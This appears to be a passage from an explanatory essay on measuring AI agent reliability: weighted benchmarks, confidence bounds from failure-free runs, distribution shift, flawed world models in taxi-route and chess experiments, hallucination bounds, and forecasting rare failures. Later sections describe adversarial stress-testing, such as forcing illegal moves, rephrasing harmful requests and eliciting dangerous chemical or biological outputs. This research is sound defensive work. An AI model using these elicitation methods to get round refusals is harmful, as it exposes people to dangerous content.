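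Benchmarks usually have a different distribution of tasks from real use because they serve a different purpose. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, distinguishes tests that look for faults from tests that estimate how often a system will fail in use. Fault-finding tests favor hard or suspicious cases. Zhao cites a classic study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in about 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

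The mix of tasks can matter more than the choice of model. Zhao cites an evaluation in which OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. If 90% of a user's questions resemble the first set and 10% resemble the second, the expected success rate is 87%. For a user with the reverse mix, it is 59%. The limit on average regret is therefore 0.13 for the first user and 0.41 for the second, although both use the same model.

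The Remote Labor Index is closer to real demand than most benchmarks, but its weights still come from how Mazeika and colleagues collected the projects. They started with the 64 categories of work on the freelance platform Upwork and excluded those they couldn't test in a standard way. These included work that requires physical labor, takes time to show results (such as improving a website's search ranking), or can't easily be judged in a web browser (such as back-end programming). They posted a job for each of the remaining 43 categories, asking freelancers for samples of past work. They recruited 358 freelancers and collected 550 projects. After adding some from other sources and filtering, they kept 240 projects in 23 categories.

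Projects in the index take about 29 hours on average, which matches a random sample of Upwork jobs. But posting one job per category doesn't reproduce how often clients commission each kind of work. Mazeika and colleagues also excluded projects that require interaction with people. This matters for world models because an agent can score well on the index without having to predict how a client will reply.

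Records of actual use would avoid some of these problems, but Zhao warns that they are incomplete too. Important kinds of task may be rare in them, privacy rules limit what they contain about each user, and users give feedback on only some of the results. A company's records also contain little information about tasks that people don't yet trust its agent with.

If testers know how common each kind of task is, they can test the hard ones more often and correct for this by weighting the results. Suppose hard tasks are 1% of use but half of the test. Each result on a hard task gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and every other result gets a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. The weighted average is an unbiased estimate of the success rate in use, but weighting cannot correct for tasks that the test leaves out.

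### How many tasks are enough

If an agent fails on a share f of tasks, the chance that it succeeds on N independent tasks in a row is (1 − f)ᴺ, or about e^(−fN) when f is small. This is below 5% when fN exceeds ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. An observer who sees no failures in N tasks can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that

failure rate ≤ 3/N.

The same figure limits the average regret, so after 300 successes in a row the regret is at most 0.01. Zhao gives the example of a company that will use a customer-support model only if it is 95% confident that fewer than 2.5% of billing conversations go seriously wrong. By this rule, 120 conversations without a serious failure are enough. One failure raises the limit from 3/N to about 4.7/N, and two raise it to 6.3/N.

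The number of possible states or texts doesn't affect this check, which is the main practical advantage of a weighted assumption. But the tasks must be independent draws from the named distribution. If 100 users each send 20 requests, and each user's requests all succeed or all fail together, 2,000 successes are only as informative as 100 independent ones, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 3% instead of 0.15%.

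The failure count must also be accurate. If a grader catches only 80% of failures, recording none in N tasks gives an upper limit of about 3.75/N on the true failure rate. On the Remote Labor Index, evaluators agreed over 94% of the time, but Zhao points out that agreement can't reveal a bias that all judges share.

The index's scores come from a private set of 230 projects. Even if the projects were random draws from a well-defined market, a score of 41.3% would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points.

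### When use or the agent changes

A record with no failures describes only the period in which it was collected. Suppose an agent completes 3,000 tasks without a failure, which limits its failure rate to 0.1%. If some kinds of task later become up to twice as common, the change-of-measure inequality with C = 2 raises the limit to 0.2%. But if 5% of requests are of a new kind, the agent could fail on all of them. The limit then rises to about 5.1%, and testing more of the old tasks can't bring it below 5%.

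This kind of drift is likely when agents improve quickly, because people who see an agent succeed at easy tasks tend to give it harder ones. The theorems concern a fixed policy, but a company may also change the agent's model, its instructions, its filters or the documents it can search. Zhao cites evidence that versions of ChatGPT only months apart behaved very differently, and recommends that anyone who makes a reliability claim state which version it covers and which changes require a new assessment.

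Collecting more data therefore takes more grading and also risks including outdated results. A team that can grade 100 tasks a week needs 30 weeks to reach 3,000, and by then the agent and its users' requests may have changed. A shorter period gives more relevant data but less of it, and so a weaker limit.

### Tasks with more than one solution

Even very low regret on real tasks would not satisfy the assumptions of Nayebi's theorems, because those tasks are rarely bets on a single event. Suppose a coding agent has to make a program read the dates in a customer's file. It can use the language's standard library, install an outside package, or write its own parser. These options work with probabilities of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.2, independently.

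If the agent can run tests and switch to another method after a failure, it succeeds with probability

1 − 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.996,

whichever method it tries first. An agent that wrongly believes its own parser is the most reliable option has zero regret, as does one that picks the order at random. Success here requires some skill at writing code and reading test results, but no knowledge of which method is likely to work.

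If the agent gets only one attempt, its choice of method matters. Picking at random succeeds with probability 0.68, a regret of 0.28. But an observer can learn little about the alternatives from low regret. If the observer knows that the agent chose the standard library, that this works with probability 0.95, and that the agent's regret is at most 0.05, then the best achievable success probability is at most 0.95/(1 − 0.05) = 1. The outside package could therefore have any success probability from 0 to 1.

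To succeed, an agent must make the distinctions that change the outcome. For example, "03/04" may mean April 3 in one customer's file and March 4 in another's. If the tests include such dates, an agent can't succeed on both files without noticing the difference. But if all the dates are like "25/12" or "12/25", a lenient parser reads them correctly, and the agent never has to learn which order each customer uses.

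A tester could attach bets to real tasks. Before anyone runs the code, the agent could choose between a bet that wins if the outside package works and a lottery with a known chance of winning. The tester would then have to install the package to see whether it works, even if the agent would have used the standard library. This is easy in a copy of a software project, but much harder when the test requires emailing a real customer.

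### Worst cases within an average

Checking every variation of every task is impossible, but testers can check a few variations of each sampled task. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, do this with 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four closely related variants. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, a model passes a family only if it answers all four variants correctly on four attempts each, for a total of 16 correct answers. The failure rate is then

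average over families of (largest error over variants and attempts),

where each error is 0 or 1. This is weighted across families and worst-case within each one. Every question has a right answer, so V\* is 1 and a model's regret equals its failure rate.

The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but passed 85.8% of families on average. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 97.8% correctly on a single try and passed 92.4% of families.

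With 2.2% of answers wrong on average and 16 answers per family, the share of failed families could be anywhere from 2.2%, if every answer in those families is wrong, to 35%, if each wrong answer is in a different family. Independent errors with equal probability would give 30%. Astra failed only 7.6% of families because its errors are concentrated in a few of them, so it is more consistent than one would expect from its single-answer score. Other models are much less consistent, and the weakest passed only 18.6% of families.

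These percentages don't estimate failure rates in everyday use. Kelly and colleagues kept an initial question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts, so the exam overrepresents questions that models get wrong. Errors in visual perception account for 73% of wrong answers, and 79 of the 136 families include images (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). Someone who uses a model only for text would probably see fewer failures. The exam also leaves out tasks with several steps, so that the results don't depend on outside tools.

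Other researchers have used similar measures. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tests models on several wordings of each question, typically seven to ten, and calls a question "brittle" for a model that answers only some of the wordings correctly. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compares the share of 618 tasks that an agent completes on all four attempts with the share it completes at least once. On one version of the tasks, the gap was 9 to 11 percentage points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and 24 to 26 points for the next three.

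Testing a few variants of a question a few times can still miss the worst case. If a model fails on 17% of the variants, it has about a 5% chance of answering 16 independently drawn ones all correctly. Passing one family of variants is therefore weak evidence about that kind of question, and it doesn't guarantee a correct answer for every way of asking it.

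## What does a weighted guarantee fail to cover?

A weighted guarantee allows a model to be completely wrong about rare cases, and it doesn't cover cases outside the distribution it averages over. A model can therefore be accurate on average and still have large errors in what it has learned about the world. In an experiment with taxi routes, models that chose a legal turn almost every time had learned a map full of impossible streets.

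### Good directions from a bad map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, on routes through Manhattan. Each route consisted of a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. The training data did not include the street map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each move has only one possible result, so a perfect world model is a correct map.

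The routes connected the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides. One training set had 2.9 million shortest paths. Another had 31 million "noisy" shortest paths, calculated after randomly changing the length of each street to imitate traffic. A third had 91 million random walks.

On new pairs of start and destination, 96% to 99% of the models' routes were valid. The model trained on shortest paths found the shortest possible route 97% of the time. All three models also scored almost 100% on the usual test of a learned world model, which checks whether the next move they rank highest is legal.

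A program can do well on that test without tracking the state of the game. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which players drop disks into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. Any column with space left is a legal choice. A program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

They therefore designed two stricter tests based on longer continuations of a route. A model "accepts" a continuation if it gives every turn in that continuation a probability above 1%.

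- The compression test uses two different routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination. The same continuations are valid after both, so the model should accept the same ones. The score is the share of cases in which it does.
- The distinction test uses two routes that lead to different situations, and looks for continuations that are valid after one route but not the other. Recall is the share of these differences that the model reproduces. Precision is the share of the model's own differences that are real.

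| Training routes | Legal next turn | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| (Correct map) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that each model's routes implied, using real streets wherever they fitted. Even the map from the random-walk model had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. To check whether random errors could explain this, they added them to correct routes at the same rate. The resulting map was much closer to the real one.

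General-purpose language models had similar gaps. In 2024, GPT-4 solved every puzzle in a set about who sits in which of three seats. But when two sets of clues left the same seating arrangements possible, it accepted the same further clues for both only 21% of the time.

### One wrong turn

A bad map matters when something forces the driver off the planned route. Vafa and colleagues simulated this by sometimes replacing the model's chosen turn with a random legal one, always leaving some way to reach the destination. The table gives the percentage of routes that were still valid, by the chance of a detour at each turn:

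| Training routes | No detours | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

The shortest paths in the training data average about 38 turns, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about a third of routes would include at least one. About the same share of routes failed, which suggests that the model rarely recovered from even one detour.

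After a detour, the driver is at an ordinary intersection, and the model could probably find a valid route if it started there. But a shortest path never contains a wrong turn, so histories with a detour have no weight in the training data. The change-of-measure inequality also gives no useful bound for these histories, because their density ratio is infinite.

The random-walk model handled detours well because its training routes were full of pointless turns. It also had about 39 times as much training data as the shortest-path model and 17 times as many parameters. However, the noisy-path model had as many parameters as the random-walk model and 14 times as much data as the shortest-path model, yet did no better than the latter. Accuracy across situations therefore seems to have depended more on how many kinds of situation the training data covered than on how much data there was. Vafa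 and colleagues found the same pattern in the board game Othello, where a model trained on synthetic games handled forced moves almost perfectly, while one trained on championship games failed immediately.

Later work improved the map without adding new routes. A standard transformer can look back at the whole route at every turn, so it doesn't have to keep track of where it is. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) added a second training task, in which a small network predicts the transformer's next internal state from its current one and the next turn. This encourages the transformer to summarize everything relevant about the route in its current state.

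On the random-walk data, the compression score rose from 0.65 for a standard transformer to 0.71, and the share of routes that were valid with 75% detours rose from 85% to 95%. The standard transformer did better than the one in the 2024 experiment, probably in part because Teoh and colleagues trained on the data six times instead of once. A model trained to predict several turns ahead also reached 95% with detours, although its compression score was only 0.64. A model can therefore become more robust to detours without getting better at recognizing that two routes lead to the same place.

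Experiments with chess complicate the case for broader training. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained models on lists of moves, without stating the rules. The models with the largest training sets made legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time on test games. The models then faced an opponent that played only legal moves, each chosen to make an illegal reply as likely as possible. Against a model trained on 16 million human games, this opponent forced an illegal move in about 38% of games that began with familiar openings and in 86% of games that began with 60 random moves.

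With the same training method, the opponent beat a model trained on 10 million random games 97% of the time, although the taxi routes suggested that random data would make the model harder to break. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that the human-game model seems sound because it favors good moves, which keep the game in familiar positions. The number of states may also matter. Manhattan has about 21 million intersection-destination pairs, so the random walks contain over 200 tokens per pair on average. No dataset could cover chess positions that thoroughly, and random games spread the available data over more of them.

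### How wrong a model can be about rare cases

The limit on the error in a single rarely visited state also applies to any set of cases. If the average error is at most ε and the set has total probability q, then

average error within the set ≤ ε/q.

For ε = 0.01, this gives:

| Share of cases, q | Limit on error within the set | Occurrences in a billion requests |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | 100 million |
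| 1% | 1 (vacuous) | 10 million |
| 0.5% | 2 (vacuous) | 5 million |
| One in a million | 10,000 (vacuous) | 1,000 |

The model can be entirely wrong about the 0.5% of cases in the third row and still use only half of its allowed error. A one-in-a-million situation hardly affects the average, but it arises about 1,000 times in a billion requests.

To limit the error in that situation to 0.1, the average error would have to be below one in 10 million. If errors are failures that a tester can count, then by the 3/N rule the tester needs 30 million random tests without a failure. A tester who can create the situation directly needs only 30, but it is hard to know which situations to create.

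Mistakes in rare situations can also cost more. Suppose a mistake in a one-in-a-million situation costs $10 million, while an ordinary mistake costs $1. Always failing in the rare situation costs an average of $10 per request, while failing in 1% of ordinary cases costs an average of one cent. A company can include these costs in the weights, but only for situations it has thought of.

### Estimating the share of cases nobody has seen

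Some cases never appear in the data at all. The missing mass is their total probability, or the chance that the next case will be new. Alan Turing found a way to estimate it from the data alone, which I. J. Good published in 1953:

missing mass ≈ (number of cases seen exactly once) / (total number of observations).

This works because an observation removed from the data at random is of a kind missing from the rest exactly when that kind appeared only once. For example, if 1,500 of 10,000 customer requests are each the only one of their kind, about 15% of future requests will be of kinds that never appeared in the data.

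How many requests are new depends on what counts as the same kind of request. Nearly all are new if two requests must match word for word, but almost none are if the only kinds are "complaint" and "question". More data doesn't always reduce the share of new requests much. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) point out that in many real distributions, a constant share of items appears exactly once however large the dataset gets.

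"Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate" uses the missing mass, the probability of facts absent from the training data, to explain why language models produce plausible falsehoods. Suppose a model's training data contains only true statements, some of them arbitrary facts, such as what a particular person had for lunch. A calibrated model, whose probabilities match how often things occur, must produce new statements about as often as real text does. But nothing in the data indicates which new statements are true, and most of the possible ones are false. The model therefore makes false statements at a rate close to the missing mass.

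Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". Their bound holds with 99% probability:

error rate ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here, s is the share of the N training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once, w is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and δ measures the model's miscalibration. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear once, a calibrated model with 100 million training examples and w = 364 has an error rate of at least 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 = 0.18. With only 10,000 examples, the third term alone is 0.90, so the bound is negative and therefore vacuous.

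The model may well remember the birthdays it has seen once. The number of these birthdays matters only because it indicates how many others are missing. The theorem doesn't apply to facts that follow a rule, such as sums. Kalai and Vempala also find no statistical reason for a model to err on facts that appear many times.

In simulations by Miao and Kearns (2025, *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*), false statements became more common roughly in proportion to the share of facts seen once. Giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples made the model less calibrated and in some cases halved its rate of false statements. But miscalibration alone may not be enough. Das and Srivastava (2026, *Innovation*) prove, under similar assumptions, that the rate of false statements depends on how often a model says anything that isn't in its training data. An uncalibrated model that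 keeps producing new statements will therefore still get many of them wrong.

Kalai and colleagues stress that a model can avoid these errors by declining to answer, but declining doesn't improve an agent's world model. Suppose a clerk always gives the same date when asked for a birthday. The true distribution then puts all its probability on that date. A model that has never seen the date can do no better on average than assign equal probability to each of 365 days, which gives an error of 0.997 in total variation distance. If a fifth of an agent's predictions concern unseen, arbitrary facts like this one, no training method can be expected to bring its average error much below 0.2.

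### Forecasting the worst case from a small test

The missing mass indicates how many new cases to expect, but not how badly a model will handle them. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tries to predict the worst failure in a large deployment from a small test that may contain no failures.

Their method doesn't just record whether a model fails on each test query. It estimates the probability of failure, which is often tiny but not zero. Let p(n) be the level that one query in n reaches or exceeds. They assume that for large n,

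−log p(n) = A/nᶜ

with constants A and c, which they estimate by fitting a line to the ten riskiest test queries on a suitable scale.

Suppose one query in 100 has a failure probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves each time the number of queries grows tenfold, so the forecast is 10⁻² for one query in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for one in 100,000. A test of 1,000 queries would almost certainly produce no failures, but the worst of 100,000 queries would fail about one time in ten. That query would hardly affect the average failure rate, adding only one in a million.

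Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 substances, then used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the highest probability of a specific harmful response among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Overall, the forecast was within a factor of 10 of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. About a third of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the test scores.

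The result is a forecast of the worst case among n draws from a distribution. This is more demanding than an average but weaker than a uniform guarantee, and it is an extrapolation, not a proven bound. The method could in principle apply to world models if someone could measure the prediction error in each situation and use it as the score.

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) note that these forecasts assume that the line stays straight well beyond the test data and that the test includes the kinds of query that cause the worst failures. If one query in 100 million makes a model comply with a request it should refuse, a test of a million queries will probably include none, but a deployment with 10 billion queries will include about 100. When they tried the method on toxic prompts from real users, the forecast was too low for all eleven models.

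Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that its worst failures become easier to forecast. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. But the training needs scores from a large simulated deployment, and they tested the results only on new tasks of the kinds they had trained on.

The forecast also assumes that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and a close match is not enough. Suppose the two distributions are identical except that deployment has a one-in-a-million chance of a disastrous query. Their total variation distance is only 0.000001, but a billion deployment queries would include about 1,000 disastrous ones.

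Even rewording a query can change the probability of a harmful response, sometimes by several orders of magnitude. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found this in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* by having a language model rephrase harmful requests in ordinary ways, without trying to trick the models they were testing. They also point out that Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one hand-picked response, although many other responses could be just as harmful. Angell, Singhal and colleagues instead estimate the total probability of harmful responses by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and correcting for the difference. This takes 10 to 20 times fewer samples than testing the original model directly.

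### Changes that no fixed weighting anticipates

Every method so far relies on data that resembles future use. New goals can break this assumption even if the environment stays the same. If users of the shortest-path taxi model start asking for routes that pass a pharmacy, the model has to continue from histories that no shortest path contains.

Spreading the weight over many possible kinds of task in advance helps only up to a point, because the weights must sum to 1. If 10,000 kinds of task are weighted equally, each gets 0.0001. An average error of 0.01 then allows the model to be completely wrong about 100 of them, and the guarantee doesn't identify which.

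People who look for failures change the weights on purpose. If failures have a probability of one in a million, someone who tries 1,000 random queries has at most a 0.1% chance of finding one, but attackers don't choose queries at random. In Balogh and Jelasity's experiment, an opponent that played random legal moves got the human-game model to make an illegal move in 11% of games from familiar openings, while an opponent that looked for weaknesses succeeded in 38%. Attackers can also share what they find, and a one-in-a-million query that grows to 1% of traffic becomes 10,000 times as common. Jones and colleagues leave for future work the case of attackers who adapt their queries to the model.

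An agent's own actions can also change the situations it meets later. The visitation distribution includes this effect as long as the agent's policy and environment stay fixed, but data from the first weeks of use may not reflect effects that build up slowly. Suppose a coding agent predicts the behavior of human-written code with an average error of 0.01 and that of its own code with an average error of 0.2. When its own code makes up 1% of a project, the agent's average error is about 0.012. After it has rewritten 80% of the project, the average is about 0.16, although neither the agent nor its instructions have changed.

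An agent can leave its training data just by running for longer. Balogh and Jelasity trained their models on games of at most 150 moves, and many of the models suddenly became extremely unreliable in longer games.

People also adapt to an agent. If customers learn that it offers a refund to anyone who complains twice, more of them will complain twice. The probability of a second complaint after a refusal will then be higher than it was in the old data. Reweighting the old data can't correct for this, because the transition probabilities have changed.

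### Do errors matter before anyone encounters them?

An error in an unvisited state arguably does no harm until the agent visits that state. For the value of a fixed policy in a fixed environment, this follows from the simulation lemma.

But if an agent uses its model to choose actions, an error in the model can keep it from visiting a state. Suppose that in the five-state row, "right" works with probability 0.8 and "left" with probability 0.95, but the agent's model predicts that "left" never works. If the goal is to reach either end and then be in the middle on the next step, the agent always goes right and succeeds with probability 0.8 instead of 0.95. The model's visitation-weighted error is still zero because the agent never tries "left", and the agent won't discover the mistake unless it explores.

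The reply is more convincing if the agent can recognize unfamiliar cases and stop to ask for help, but such cases don't always look unusual. The taxi models failed at ordinary intersections after a single wrong turn, and Angell and colleagues' rephrased requests meant much the same as the originals.

The harm from a first visit also depends on how quickly someone notices the error and whether they can undo the damage. If an agent handles 10 million requests a day, a one-in-a-million situation comes up about 10 times a day. If finding and fixing the error takes two weeks, it will affect about 140 people. That may be acceptable if the agent misread a date, but not if it deleted a customer's database.
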